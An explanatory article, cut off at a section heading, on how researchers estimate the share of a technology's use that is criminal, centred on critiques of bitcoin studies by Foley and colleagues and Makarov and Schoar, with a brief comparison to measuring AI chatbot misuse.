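# Estimating and forecasting how much of a new technology's use is misuse, from cryptocurrency to AI

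## What a misuse share measures

The misuse share of a technology is the fraction of its use that is criminal or otherwise harmful. People tend to ask for this figure while a technology is still new. Attempts to estimate it are best recorded for cryptocurrency, a kind of digital money that people can send to one another without a bank. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, linked 46% of transactions in bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, to illegal activity. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, put illegal transactions, scams and gambling together at less than 3% of bitcoin volume. Garcia (2026), in *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*, reported that Chainalysis, a private firm that traces cryptocurrency for governments and companies, put the illicit share of all crypto volume in 2025 below 1%. CryptoPotato's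 *North Korea, Russia, and Stablecoins Fuel $154B Illicit Crypto Surge* gives the denominator of the Chainalysis figure as attributed volume, where attribution means linking an address or account to a known person or organisation.

All three sound like answers to one question, how much of cryptocurrency's use is criminal. They differ in what they count.

### The share and its units

Write M for the amount of misuse in some period and L for the amount of legitimate use. The misuse share is then

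s = M / (M + L)

with misuse as the numerator and all use as the denominator. Neither letter has a value until someone picks a unit, and the choice can move the answer a long way. Take an invented payment app with 100 users. In one month 20 of them use it only to buy illegal drugs, making ten payments of $20 each. The other 80 make five payments of $90 each, all lawful.

| | Users | Transactions | Money |
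|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (M) | 20 | 200 | $4,000 |
| Legitimate use (L) | 80 | 400 | $36,000 |
| Misuse share (s) | 20% | 33% | 10% |

All three shares are correct and describe the same month. The shares for Bitcoin vary in a similar way. Foley and colleagues estimate that illegal use made up 46% of transactions, 26% of users and 23% of dollar value, because illegal users paid more often and in smaller amounts.

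Even after choosing a unit, researchers must decide how to count and classify it. A single bitcoin transaction can pay several people at once, so Foley and colleagues split each one into separate payments, which turned 219.6 million recorded transactions into 815.4 million. Users are hard to classify because one person may buy both drugs and groceries. Foley and colleagues describe their illegal users as people who use bitcoin primarily for illegal purposes, so occasional offenders count as legitimate. *Quality over Quantity* (Smolenkova, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) applies a much wider rule to transactions, counting one as illicit if any address taking part in it has an illicit label. Researchers must also decide what counts as misuse. Makarov and Schoar's 3% includes gambling, which is legal in many places.

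### A different share: how much crime uses the technology

People often confuse the misuse share with the technology's share of crime, the fraction of some type of crime that uses the technology. Suppose that the 20 drug buyers in the example live in a town where another 380 people buy drugs with cash. The app's share of drug buying is 20 out of 400, or 5%, while its misuse share is 20% of users. If N stands for the crimes of that type that do not involve the technology, the second quantity is

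t = M / (M + N)

The two fractions have the same numerator if M covers only that type of crime, but their denominators can grow independently. If the app's lawful users rise from 80 to 980 and the number of people buying drugs with it stays the same, the misuse share drops from 20% to 2%, while the app's share of drug buying stays at 5%.

So t can be large even when s is small. Foley and colleagues quote a darknet-market operator's estimate that bitcoin accounted for 98% of transactions on the market. Transparency International U.S. (2026) defines stablecoins as digital assets designed to hold a stable value, often through a peg to a currency such as the dollar. Garcia reported that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit crypto volume in Chainalysis's latest count. Neither figure measures the share of bitcoin or stablecoin use that is criminal.

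Knowing one share can help in calculating the other. M equals s times all use and also t times all crime of the type, so someone who knows the size of a black market and the technology's share of it can calculate the amount of misuse. In the example, 5% of 400 buyers and 20% of 100 users are both 20.

### Why early figures matter

A misuse share is harder to interpret when a technology has many uses. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, define a general-purpose technology as one that many sectors use as an input, that has inherent potential for technical improvement, and that makes research more productive in the sectors that adopt it. They give the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as likely cases. AI fits this definition better than bitcoin, which is used mostly for payment and speculation. Much of the legitimate use of a general-purpose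 technology develops after the first estimates of misuse come out, so an early share may be accurate for its year and still be a poor guide to the technology's later use.

Officials, however, make decisions before better data is available. *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, by Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, describes a leaked 2012 assessment in which FBI analysts warned that police would have difficulty identifying bitcoin's users and obtaining transaction records. The European Central Bank raised similar worries that year. In March 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a proposed $100 million cryptocurrency fund amid concerns that included the lack of regulation. Legislators now use the annual counts. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* criticises a bill for leaving many crypto transactions unmonitored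 and cites Chainalysis's 2026 crime report.

The misuse share matters to investors because an asset's value may depend on illegal demand. Foley and colleagues argue that a significant part of bitcoin's value as a payment system comes from illegal trade, which would make the price vulnerable to effective policing. Makarov and Schoar reject the idea that criminal demand explains the high valuations and point to speculation instead.

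Suppose a developer adds a safeguard that slows down every user equally. It affects 99 legitimate uses for each misuse if the misuse share is 1%, and slightly more than one if the share is 46%. The share alone does not settle whether the safeguard is worth having, because one misuse can do far more harm than another, and the share weights all misuses equally (or by price, if it is measured in money).

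### How the bitcoin ledger works

Bitcoin has run since January 2009. It records its transactions in the blockchain, a ledger that anyone can download. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the paper that proposed the system, compares the ledger to a stock exchange's public tape, which shows the time and size of each trade but not the parties.

The ledger identifies users by addresses, which are strings of letters and digits, instead of names. Anyone can pay into an address, but paying out requires its private key, a secret code that the owner holds. Addresses cost nothing to create. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) explains that a user can generate a new one at any time, so it is common for one person to control many.

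Change also complicates the count. Bitcoin's rules do not allow anyone to spend only part of a sum received. A person who received 50 bitcoins in one payment and now owes somebody 30 has to send all 50. The payee gets 30, and the other 20 come back to the payer, often at a new address. The ledger shows both amounts but does not identify which is the payment and which is the change (Möser and Narayanan 2021, *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*). Someone who adds up the ledger will therefore count 50 bitcoins for a payment of 30. The extra 20 are spurious volume, meaning recorded transfers that do not move anything between different owners.

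Analysts group addresses into clusters that they infer each belong to one owner. Their main rule is to assign all the addresses that fund a transaction to the same owner, because the sender needs the private key to each. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and another spends from B and C, they assign all three to one owner. In the Bitcoin paper, Nakamoto had already warned that such payments would reveal common ownership. Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the rule to the ledger of April 2013 and reduced about 12 million addresses to at most 6.6 million users.

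Clustering addresses does not reveal who owns them. To find out, Meiklejohn and colleagues carried out 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, shops and other services, noted which addresses the services used, and tagged 1,070 addresses by hand. They then added a second clustering rule, which guesses the change address in a payment, and the resulting clusters let them attach names to more than 1.8 million addresses.

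Clustering can split one user into several or merge several users into one. Two addresses that their owner never spends together look like two users, so the number of clusters tends to exceed the number of people. Makarov and Schoar call the number of clusters a lower bound on the number of distinct entities, but this kind of splitting pushes the count up. Wrong merges do more damage, since a single false link can join two large clusters. An early version of Meiklejohn and colleagues' change rule merged the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road, among others, into one supposed owner with 1.6 million addresses. Such errors persist, and Schnoering and colleagues were still building tools to flag suspicious merges in 2026. Möser and Narayanan tested how clustering quality affects two typical analyses, one of which followed money from darknet markets to exchanges,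 and found results off by at least 11% to 14% without a full clustering.

### What an observer sees

The ledger shows the time, amount, and sending and receiving addresses of every recorded transfer, but not what the money bought. An observer can't tell a payment for cannabis from a payment for socks without knowing who owns the receiving address.

Darknet markets are among the easier address owners to identify. These are websites, reachable only through anonymising software, where vendors sell drugs and other illegal goods. A buyer deposits coins at an address belonging to the market, which holds them until the vendor reports sending the goods. Once an investigator has identified the market's addresses, they can recognise its customers' deposits.

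The denominator can also be incomplete, because some trades happen inside exchanges, the companies where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that two customers of the same exchange can trade through its internal books without the trade appearing on the ledger. A total built on ledger data omits these trades, whether or not they are misuse.

Mixers pool the coins of many customers and pay them out again so that an observer cannot easily match payer to recipient. In CoinJoin, which Smolenkova and colleagues study, several people build one transaction together. The shared-input rule fails there because the inputs belong to different people. Some people mix coins to hide a crime and others to keep their finances private, so using a mixer does not by itself put a transfer in M or in L.

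Privacy coins conceal the record itself. Monero hides the sender's key among a group of others, and Zcash can hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. *BlockSci* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2017) describes Zcash's private addresses as unreadable to the public by design. The software it presents, which Makarov and Schoar later used to read the bitcoin ledger, did not support Monero in its first release. If criminals move from bitcoin to such coins, bitcoin's misuse share falls while the amount of crime stays the same. This is displacement, the movement of misusers to a tool that is harder to observe.

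Most bitcoin addresses have no public label marking them as licit or illicit. Smolenkova and colleagues gathered labels from several public collections and matched them to the ledger up to February 2025. Of 1.37 billion addresses, 33,229 had an illicit label and 251,083 a licit one. The illicit addresses were 0.0024% of all addresses and about 12% of labelled ones. If every unlabelled address were illicit, the illicit share of all addresses would be 99.98%. None of these figures is a sensible estimate of bitcoin's misuse share, and commercial firms hold labels of their own, but the range gives an idea of how much the share depends on how unlabelled addresses are treated.

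AI has no public ledger. The company that runs a hosted chatbot holds any record of what people ask it, and outsiders see only what the company chooses or has to disclose. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no record anywhere, so even the total amount of use is unknown. A chatbot provider can read the request itself, whereas someone studying a blockchain has to infer a payment's purpose from who received it. But the provider sees only its own customers' requests, and it too has to choose a unit. If a person sends 200 ordinary messages and one asking for help with a phishing email, that is one misuser if the provider counts people and one message in 201 if it counts messages.

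## Estimating illegal bitcoin use from known offenders

Many bitcoin users are unlabelled, so Foley and colleagues started with a seed sample of users they had grounds to call offenders and extrapolated from it to everyone else on the ledger. Their data run from bitcoin's first block on 3 January 2009 to the end of April 2017. Researchers still cite the results. *Crypto Capture of Foreign Aid*, a paper on whether corrupt elites launder aid money through cryptocurrency, for example, quotes the estimates that illegal activity accounts for 46% of bitcoin transactions and $76 billion a year.

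### Preparing the ledger

Foley and colleagues started with 815.4 million single payments, most of which were not purchases. They removed 208.3 million fees and block rewards (the new coins that go to whoever adds a block to the ledger), and 71.1 million payments of change. Another 144.7 million were worth less than $1. These small payments, which people use as messages, tests or tips, made up 17.8% of the count but less than 0.0001% of the value.

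They also removed the exchanges they could identify, along with 88.4 million transactions, reasoning that swapping dollars for bitcoin is not trade in goods or services. That left 302.8 million payments. Makarov and Schoar, by contrast, keep exchanges in their total. For statistics about users, Foley and colleagues count each payment twice, once for the sender and once for the recipient, which gives about 606 million transactions worth $1.9 trillion among 106 million users.

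These choices affect the result before any estimation starts. If the data had included the payments under $1 and all of them were lawful, the illegal share of transactions would be about 31% instead of 46%. The illegal share of dollar value would not change.

### The seed sample

Foley and colleagues searched news reports and US court records for cases where police had seized bitcoin. They list five major seizures between December 2012 and October 2013, including the FBI's seizures from the drug market Silk Road and from its operator, Ross Ulbricht. In some cases the authorities later auctioned the coins publicly, so the researchers could find the sales on the ledger and trace the coins back to the addresses that had held them. They identified 1,016 users this way (1,041 in their table of results).

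Nearly all the rest came from the markets themselves. WalletExplorer, a website that attaches names to clusters of addresses, had identified the central wallets of 17 darknet markets, partly by making small test payments to them. Foley and colleagues labelled as illegal the users who had sent bitcoin to these wallets or received bitcoin from them, about 6.2 million in all. Another 448 users came from darknet forums, where sellers post addresses for payment and buyers post them when complaining that goods never arrived.

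The assumption that people were buying illegal things on these markets is safe. For *An EU-focused analysis of drug supply on the AlphaBay marketplace*, Christin (2017) made 27 copies over two years of the listings and customer feedback on AlphaBay, the leading darknet market of 2016. Drugs in seven main categories made up €163 million of the €204 million in sales that Christin could classify, and the rest included stolen card numbers and login details.

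The number of users is less trustworthy, since each "user" is a cluster and one person can have several. According to Drug Policy Facts' *Law Enforcement Largely Ineffective Against Illegal Dark Net Markets*, AlphaBay had over 200,000 users and 40,000 vendors during its existence. Seventeen markets of that size would have had around 4 million users and vendors in total if nobody had joined more than one, and most of the 17 were presumably smaller. Foley and colleagues accept that their user counts are too high but argue that the percentages are less affected, because clustering also splits lawful users.

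Some seed users made far too many transactions to be ordinary customers. The roughly 1,500 users identified from seizures and forums made 38.8 million transactions, an average of about 26,000 each, while the median bitcoin user made three. Clusters this active may belong to businesses or hold many people's money.

### Extrapolating through the network

Foley and colleagues used two methods to get from the seed sample to all illegal users. One relies on who trades with whom. If police have seized coins from A, B and C, and X trades almost entirely with those three, X is probably an offender too. The researchers adapted an algorithm called Smart Local Moving, which sorts the members of a network into communities that trade mostly among themselves:

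1. Put every seed user in the illegal community and everyone else in the legal one.
2. Take each user in turn. Work out what fraction of the user's transactions are with members of the user's own community, and compare it with that community's fraction of all transactions. If the user's fraction is at least as high, the user stays. If it is lower, the user moves to the other community.
3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass moves nobody.

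Suppose the legal community accounts for 60% of all transactions, and one of its members makes five of their ten payments within it. Since 50% is less than 60%, that member moves to the illegal community. The move slightly changes both communities' totals. It also changes the share of payments made within their own community for everyone who trades with that member, so the algorithm has to repeat the comparison.

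A user can be placed in the illegal community without doing most of their trade there. That community ended up with about 46% of transactions, so someone who made two transactions, one with each community, counts as an illegal user. Both transactions then count as illegal, because the method classifies users and treats all of a user's transactions the same way. At least a quarter of bitcoin users made two transactions or fewer.

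The algorithm can also move seed users into the legal community, for example if police seized coins from somebody who used bitcoin mainly for lawful purchases. It did so for 2.8% of the seed sample.

### Detection-controlled estimation

The other method starts from users' characteristics. The seed sample is not a random draw of offenders, because someone who trades often and directly with a known market is easier to spot than someone who trades rarely. Searching for users who share the traits that distinguish the sample could therefore miss offenders who are harder to detect. Tax authorities have the same problem, since the evaders they catch may not resemble those they miss. Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation for such cases around 1990, and researchers have applied it to tax evasion, corporate fraud and safety violations at nuclear plants.

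The method models offending and detection together. For each user i:

Offending: Y₁ᵢ = x₁ᵢβ₁ + ε₁ᵢ, and the user is illegal if Y₁ᵢ > 0

Detection: Y₂ᵢ = x₂ᵢβ₂ + ε₂ᵢ, and an illegal user is in the seed sample if Y₂ᵢ > 0

Here x stands for the user's characteristics, β for the weight on each characteristic, and ε for chance. A logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−xβ)), turns the two weighted sums xβ into Iᵢ, the probability that the user is illegal, and Dᵢ, the probability that the user is detected if illegal.

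Nobody can observe I or D directly. The data show only whether a user is in the seed sample. An illegal user whom the researchers detected is in it, and this has probability I × D. A user outside it is either legal, with probability 1 − I, or illegal and undetected, with probability I × (1 − D), and these add up to 1 − I × D. The log-likelihood of the data is then

log L = Σ log(IᵢDᵢ) over the seed sample + Σ log(1 − IᵢDᵢ) over everyone else

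A computer searches for the weights that make this as large as possible. The researchers then assign each user to the legal or illegal group based on their estimated I.

The likelihood assigns zero probability to a legal user appearing in the seed sample, so the fitting step assumes a false-positive rate of zero. The model then reclassifies 10.2% of the seed sample as legal, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

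A more basic difficulty is that I and D appear only as a product. The seed sample contains 5.9% of all users. That fits a world where 24% of users are illegal and researchers detect a quarter of them, and it fits equally well a world where 12% are illegal and they detect half. To tell these apart, the model needs instruments, which are characteristics that affect offending but not detection, or the reverse. (It can also lean on the assumed shape of the curves, but that is weaker support.)

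Most of the instruments are in the equation for offending. Several measure how many darknet markets were open when a user was active, and how much all bitcoin and the main privacy coins (Monero, Dash and Zcash) were worth at the time. Others measure the user's conduct, such as the fraction of their money that moved in the week after a raid, hack or scam closed a market, and their use of mixers or payments to themselves. The instrument in the equation for detection is whether the user started before October 2013, when the FBI seized Silk Road's coins, because anyone who arrived later could not have been caught in that seizure. Both equations include transaction size and frequency, length of activity and repeat trading with the same partner.

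Foley and colleagues justify some of these instruments with an argument about police seizures, but seizures supplied only about a thousand of the 6.2 million seed users. Practically all the others were detected through contact with one of 17 market wallets. A raid in 2013 has no obvious bearing on whether such contact shows up on the ledger. Mixing can hide it, because a buyer who sends coins through a mixer before depositing them may have no direct link to the market's wallet, and so may never enter the seed sample. Foley and colleagues reason that mixing can't affect detection because police took all the coins in a market's account, whatever their history, but that reasoning applies only to users identified through seizures.

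They tested several of these assumptions by including one instrument at a time in both equations. The share of users stayed between 23% and 26%. Including mixing in both equations hardly changed the other shares. Including the number of open markets in both raised the illegal share of transactions from 47% to 52% and the share of bitcoin holdings from 51% to 79%. The estimate for users is fairly stable across these versions, but the estimate for holdings depends heavily on a single assumption.

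### Results by unit and over time

Foley and colleagues' headline figures are the midpoints between the two methods.

| Illegal share of | Seed sample alone | Network method | Detection-controlled estimation | Midpoint | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5.9% | 29.1% | 23.2% | 26.2% | 20–32% |
| Transactions | 32.4% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 46.2% | 41–51% |
| Dollar value | 13.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% | 23.1% | 16–30% |
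| Holdings | 45.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% | 49.2% | 38–60% |

They calculated the intervals by refitting the detection model on 200 random samples of users and adding an allowance for users whom the network method could not classify with confidence. The intervals show how much the estimate might change with a different sample of users. They don't account for errors in the seed labels, the clustering or the filters, because those errors are the same in every sample.

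In a summary from early 2018, Foley and colleagues linked 25% of bitcoin users and 44% of transactions to illegal activity, which they put at $72 billion a year. Revising the model later changed these shares by no more than about two percentage points.

The figures in the table cover all eight years combined, and the yearly figures are quite different. Foley and colleagues estimate that for much of the period, 60% to 80% of transactions were illegal, and the illegal share of users was closer to half than to a quarter. The shares were high in 2009, when hardly anyone used bitcoin, and again from 2011, the year Silk Road opened, until the beginning of 2016, after which they fell steadily. The overall averages are lower than the shares in most individual years because so many of the lawful users arrived in the last two years.

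In their account, the illegal share fell because legal use grew faster than illegal use. Between the start of 2016 and April 2017, the estimated number of illegal users rose from about 21 million to 27 million, while the number of legal users rose from about 21 million to 77 million. In April 2017, illegal users were making 37 million transactions a year, worth $76 billion, and held about $7 billion in bitcoin.

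The user figures are weak evidence that illegal use was still growing. The estimate of 27 million illegal users in April 2017 is almost as high as the 27.8 million estimated for the entire eight years, even though the median user was active for only a month. The April count must therefore be close to a running total, which cannot fall. Foley and colleagues also describe the amount of illegal activity in April 2017 as close to its all-time high, which is consistent with either a plateau or continued growth.

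### How much depends on the labelling rule

Before any extrapolation, the seed sample accounts for 32% of all transactions, which is about seven-tenths of the final estimate. For holdings, it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the final estimate. The extrapolation adds more than 21 million users, but they made only about four transactions each, compared with 31.5 for the average seed user. The headline figure therefore depends mainly on the rule that created the seed sample, which counts all of a user's activity as illegal if that user has ever dealt with a darknet market.

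If a person pays once into a market and makes 30 ordinary purchases from people in the legal community, all 31 transactions start out classified as illegal. The network method should move this person to the legal community, since only one of the 31 transactions was with the illegal community. If the same person instead makes 15 payments to the illegal community and 16 to the legal one, 48% of the payments are illegal. This is just above the illegal community's overall share, so the person stays in that community and the 16 lawful payments still count as illegal. An unlabelled company that received coins from a market also enters the seed sample with all its transactions. Makarov and Schoar's recount handles such pass-through addresses differently.

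AlphaBay's accounts give a rough idea of how much this matters. Christin quotes a US court filing that put deposits at AlphaBay at about $450 million from May 2015 to February 2017. His own count, based on customer feedback, came to $223 million. He suspects the court figure is too high because coins passing through mixers can be counted twice, and he describes his own as conservative. Even the court figure is only about $245 million a year, or 0.3% of the $76 billion a year that Foley and colleagues attribute to illegal users.

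Illegal use extends beyond one market, so a closer comparison is with the seed users who traded with the 17 markets. Their transactions over the whole period totaled $221 billion counting both sides of each payment, or at least $110 billion in actual transfers. Christin found that AlphaBay had taken in at least as much as all other darknet markets combined took in between 2011 and 2015. Using the court's figure for AlphaBay, that implies less than $1 billion for all of them together. This total leaves out other markets' sales after 2015, and each sale can move money twice, when the buyer deposits it and when the seller withdraws it. Even with generous allowances for both, darknet purchases can explain only a small part of the money that the seed users moved.

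The size of payments supports the same conclusion. Foley and colleagues' totals for April 2017 imply an average illegal payment of about $2,050, while the average sale on AlphaBay in Christin's data was about $100.

Some of the unexplained money may well be criminal, since drug vendors have to move their earnings and some people who buy stolen cards also launder money. Foley and colleagues think the seed sample is mostly sound because both methods left about 90% or more of it in the illegal group. But both methods use that same sample to determine what an illegal user looks like. If half of the seed users' transactions were lawful, the overall share would fall from 46% to 30%, even if every extrapolated user was an offender.

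This also weakens the argument that the estimates are sound because the two methods agree. Foley and colleagues call the closeness of the results, 45.7% and 46.7% of transactions, perhaps their most rigorous test, since the methods use different information and assumptions. The methods do extrapolate differently, but they share the filters, the clusters and a seed sample that supplies most of each total. The trade network provides better evidence for their estimates. The users that detection-controlled estimation classes as illegal are about four times as densely connected by trade as those it classes as legal, although the method doesn't use data on who trades with whom. This suggests it has found people who do deal with each other, though some of that density would arise simply because each market wallet has a great many customers.

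Estimates from other classifiers vary. Foley and colleagues cite a study by Yin and Vatrapu, whose best-performing algorithms classified between 11% and 30% of a sample of bitcoin users as illegal.

### How much of the falling trend is built in

Anyone projecting the illegal share of bitcoin use forward will start from its decline after 2015. In detection-controlled estimation, part of that decline comes from the choice of predictors. The model estimates a user's probability of offending partly from conditions on the dates when the user was active, so two people who behave identically, one in 2013 and one in 2017, get different probabilities.

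These conditions strongly affect a user's estimated probability of offending. When the number of open darknet markets rises by one standard deviation, the probability rises by 66%, for example from 20% to 33%. Bitcoin's market value has an even larger effect in the opposite direction. Mixing and payments to oneself, the most direct signs of concealment, raise the probability by only about 6%.

Foley and colleagues estimated the size and direction of these effects from the data, but they assumed that the conditions could influence offending and not detection. If many criminals had moved by 2017 to new markets missing from the list of 17, fewer recent users would enter the seed sample. The detection equation has no term for such a fall in detection, so the model's estimate of crime would tend to fall instead.

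The network method, which uses no dates, also gives a declining illegal share, but the decline is less steep. The difference shows in the average conditions when each method's illegal and legal users were active. Google search interest in bitcoin, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 25 for illegal users and 30 for legal users under the network method, compared with 19 and 31 under detection-controlled estimation. The average number of open markets was nearly the same for illegal and legal users under the network method (17.2 and 17.1), but differed more under detection-controlled estimation (18.0 and 16.9).

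A comparison of early and late users shows the difference more clearly. Combining the reported averages with the sizes of the groups gives the following approximate shares:

| Illegal share of users who | Network method | Detection-controlled estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Started before October 2013 | 45% | 70% |
| Started later | 28% | 20% |

The network method therefore supports a fall, but a much smaller one than detection-controlled estimation does. The trajectory that Foley and colleagues publish averages the two methods' estimates.

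Even the gentler fall may be too steep. As Foley and colleagues describe the network method, it compares the share of each user's transactions that are with the illegal community to that community's share of all transactions over the whole period, about 46%. But people can trade only with others who are active at the same time. In a year when the illegal community accounts for 70% of transactions, a lawful user who picks trading partners at random will make about 70% of their transactions with it, and the method will class them as illegal. In a year when the figure is 20%, it will class the same user as legal. The method would therefore tend to overstate illegal use in high years and understate it in low ones.

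Chainalysis counted payments to darknet markets without either kind of extrapolation. CyberScoop's *Here's another sign that criminals are breaking away from bitcoin* reports that, by this count, 30% of bitcoin transactions went to darknet markets in 2012 and less than 1% in 2017. These figures cover a narrower kind of use and depend on how many markets the firm had identified in each year. The 2017 figure also includes eight months that Foley and colleagues' data do not cover. The count is still good evidence that the illegal share fell a lot, but there is much weaker evidence for how large the share was, particularly for the estimate of 60–80% in the early years.

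### AlphaBay and the move to Monero

Foley and colleagues attribute the decline to growth in lawful use and to some criminals switching to more private cryptocurrencies. To test for this switching, they used AlphaBay's announcement on 22 August 2016 that it would accept Monero. The announcement should affect only people trading illegally, so they compared illegal and legal bitcoin transactions over the eight weeks before and after it. This difference-in-differences design uses the change in legal transactions to estimate how illegal transactions would have changed without the announcement.

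Before the announcement, illegal users made about 217,000 transactions a day. Afterward, they made about 90,000 fewer a day, relative to legal users. Foley and colleagues report that the change came quickly and that the two groups had followed similar trends before it.

The 90,000 transactions are too many to have moved to Monero. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) counts every transaction on Monero's ledger. The daily count jumped by more than 80% on the day of the announcement and peaked at 4,444 on 3 September, two days after AlphaBay's buyers could start paying in Monero. If the 90,000 includes both sides of each payment, as most of Foley and colleagues' figures do, it represents 45,000 payments, which is still about ten times Monero's total on its busiest day. AlphaBay was also too small to account for that many. The court filing that Christin quotes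 gives about 4 million bitcoin transactions for AlphaBay over 22 months, or roughly 6,000 a day.

Foley and colleagues suggest that other markets may have adopted Monero at about the same time, but the peak of 4,444 Monero users already includes users from every market. A more likely explanation is that legal transactions grew faster after August than before, which would widen the gap between legal and illegal users even if nobody left bitcoin. Legal use was growing very fast in 2016. The result may also reflect a drop in transactions by a large business that the methods had classed as illegal, since a few clusters make tens of thousands of transactions each.

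Some illegal trade did move from bitcoin to Monero, since the timing of the jump in Monero's traffic is hard to explain otherwise. By early 2017, AlphaBay's vendors were selling about $60,000 a day of items that buyers could pay for in Monero, or 10% of the market's total, in up to 1,000 transactions. This is an upper limit on Monero payments, because buyers could also pay for almost all of those items in bitcoin. Items sold only for Monero brought in no more than $100 a day. On these numbers, the move to Monero can account for only a small part of the fall in bitcoin's illegal share up to April 2017, and the growth of lawful use probably explains most of it.

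### Crimes missing from the seed sample

The errors discussed so far mostly raise the estimate, but Foley and colleagues point to one that lowers it. Their seed sample consists almost entirely of people who used darknet markets and includes few examples of theft, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), money laundering or evasion of capital controls. The two methods can still detect these other offenders if they transact with darknet users or behave like them, but otherwise count them as legal users.

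For theft, the omission seems small. Roberts (2018) reports Chainalysis's figures for bitcoin stolen in hacks: at least $3 million in 2013, $95 million in 2016, and $172 million in total from 2013 to 2017, at the prices of the time. Even the 2016 figure is about one eight-hundredth of Foley and colleagues' $76 billion a year. Laundering adds further transfers, but the stolen bitcoin would have to move hundreds of times to make a visible difference to the illegal share.

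Evasion of capital controls could be much larger, because people doing it may be moving their savings rather than the price of a drug order. These methods are also less likely to detect it than any other offence. Someone who buys bitcoin in one country and sells it in another looks like an investor and trades largely through exchanges, whose transactions Foley and colleagues removed at the start.

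## Recounting bitcoin use by identifying the parties

Makarov and Schoar identified the parties behind as much of bitcoin's volume as they could, and counted as illegal only the money that reached services they had identified as illegal. They did not extrapolate from known offenders. Their copy of the ledger runs to 28 June 2021 and contains 652 million transactions and 896 million addresses.

They grouped addresses with the shared-input rule, leaving out CoinJoin transactions, and collected names from forums, public websites and Crystal Blockchain, a commercial tracing database. This gave them 1,043 named entities, including 393 exchanges, 86 gambling sites, 151 darknet markets and other illegal services, 227 ransomware attackers and 35 scammers. Most of the others were mining pools, online wallets and payment processors.

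WalletExplorer, which Foley and colleagues relied on to find both exchanges and darknet markets, covers fewer than 280 entities. In a 2022 revision of their paper, Makarov and Schoar note that its information on some of the largest exchanges, including Coinbase and Bitfinex, is missing or incomplete. Its coverage of the exchanges that mattered before 2017 may have been better, but any gap would have affected the 46% estimate, because exchanges that Foley and colleagues didn't recognise stayed in the data as ordinary users. Even after filtering, the most active "user" in their data had almost 11.4 million transactions and 4.4 million counterparties, so it was presumably a large service.

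### Removing spurious volume

Makarov and Schoar divide the volume on the ledger into three parts. Internal volume is what a cluster sends to itself, such as change. Pass-through volume is money moving through short-lived addresses. Real volume is the remaining transfers, which are between different owners and make up only 10% of the total.

Much of the pass-through volume comes from peeling chains, in which an owner pays out a large sum a little at a time and sends the change to a new address at every step. Mining pools, which divide newly created coins among people who contribute computing power, often pay their members this way. In one example, the pool AntPool started with 100 bitcoins at one address, paid 100 miners and sent the change to a new address. From there it paid 20 more miners and sent the change to another new address. The chain went on for another 152 steps, until 0.002 bitcoins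 were left for the last two miners.

Each step in a peeling chain records the entire remaining balance on the ledger again. A chain that starts with 100 bitcoins and pays out one at a time records 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 bitcoins of transfers, although only 100 went to anyone else. Exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken use these chains, and hackers use them to hide where a ransom went. The shared-input rule cannot link the addresses in a chain, because the owner spends from each one separately.

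Makarov and Schoar treat a cluster as a link in a chain if it has one incoming and one outgoing transaction and passes all the money on within a week. They delete the cluster and record the money as going directly from the sender before it to the recipients after it. About 256 million clusters met this test, accounting for 53% of all volume on the ledger.

Another 34 million short-lived clusters, with 4% of the volume, had a more complicated pattern of payments. For these, the researchers divide each outgoing payment among the original senders in proportion to what they put in. If A sent such a cluster six bitcoins and B sent it two, three-quarters of everything the cluster pays out counts as A's. Some of these clusters pay each other in a loop, so following the money step by step would never end. The researchers instead solve for all the clusters in a loop at once.

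These figures imply that pass-through volume is about 57% of the total and internal volume about a third. The boundary between the two has little meaning, because under a better clustering rule more chains would count as belonging to one owner, and their volume would move from pass-through to internal. The 2022 revision combines them as spurious volume.

The one-week rule can remove real users from the data. Someone who buys bitcoin, withdraws it from the exchange and spends it all at a shop two days later can meet every condition. The ledger then appears to show the exchange paying the shop, and the withdrawal no longer counts as a separate transfer. The rule also misses chains whose owner waits longer than a week between steps, so these still count as real volume. The 10% could therefore be somewhat too low or too high.

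### Large clusters without a name

Many of the largest clusters had no name even after this work. Makarov and Schoar took the 10,000 unknown clusters with the most volume and looked for those that behaved like exchanges. They classed a cluster as a likely exchange, broker or trading desk if it met either of two conditions:

- It received regular payments from miners.
- More than 50% of its incoming bitcoins came from known exchanges, and more than 40% of its outgoing bitcoins went to them.

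The percentages came from the behaviour of identified entities. A typical exchange receives 52% of its bitcoins from other exchanges and sends 53% to them, while a typical gambling site receives 29% from exchanges and sends 21% to them. In all, 4,507 clusters qualified, and they received 63% of the bitcoins sent to the 10,000.

The 50% threshold is so close to the average for exchanges that many exchanges probably fail it. The larger concern is that other parties could pass it, such as a wealthy investor who buys on one exchange and sells on another, or a money launderer who does the same for clients. The averages do not show how often this happens.

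The thresholds affect how much of bitcoin's use looks like trading. Known exchanges received about 40% of real volume, and likely exchanges and trading desks another 20%. A further 20% went from these two groups to other unknown clusters. Makarov and Schoar add these shares and link about 80% of real volume to exchanges and trading, though their introduction gives 75%. Without the 4,507 clusters, they could be sure only of the first 40% and of whatever the known exchanges sent out.

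A link to an exchange does not prove speculation, either. If someone buys bitcoin on an exchange and withdraws it to pay for drugs, the withdrawal counts toward the 80%.

The estimate of illegal use does not depend on these thresholds, because its numerator includes only money sent to named services and its denominator includes all real volume, whoever received it.

### Money reaching illegal services

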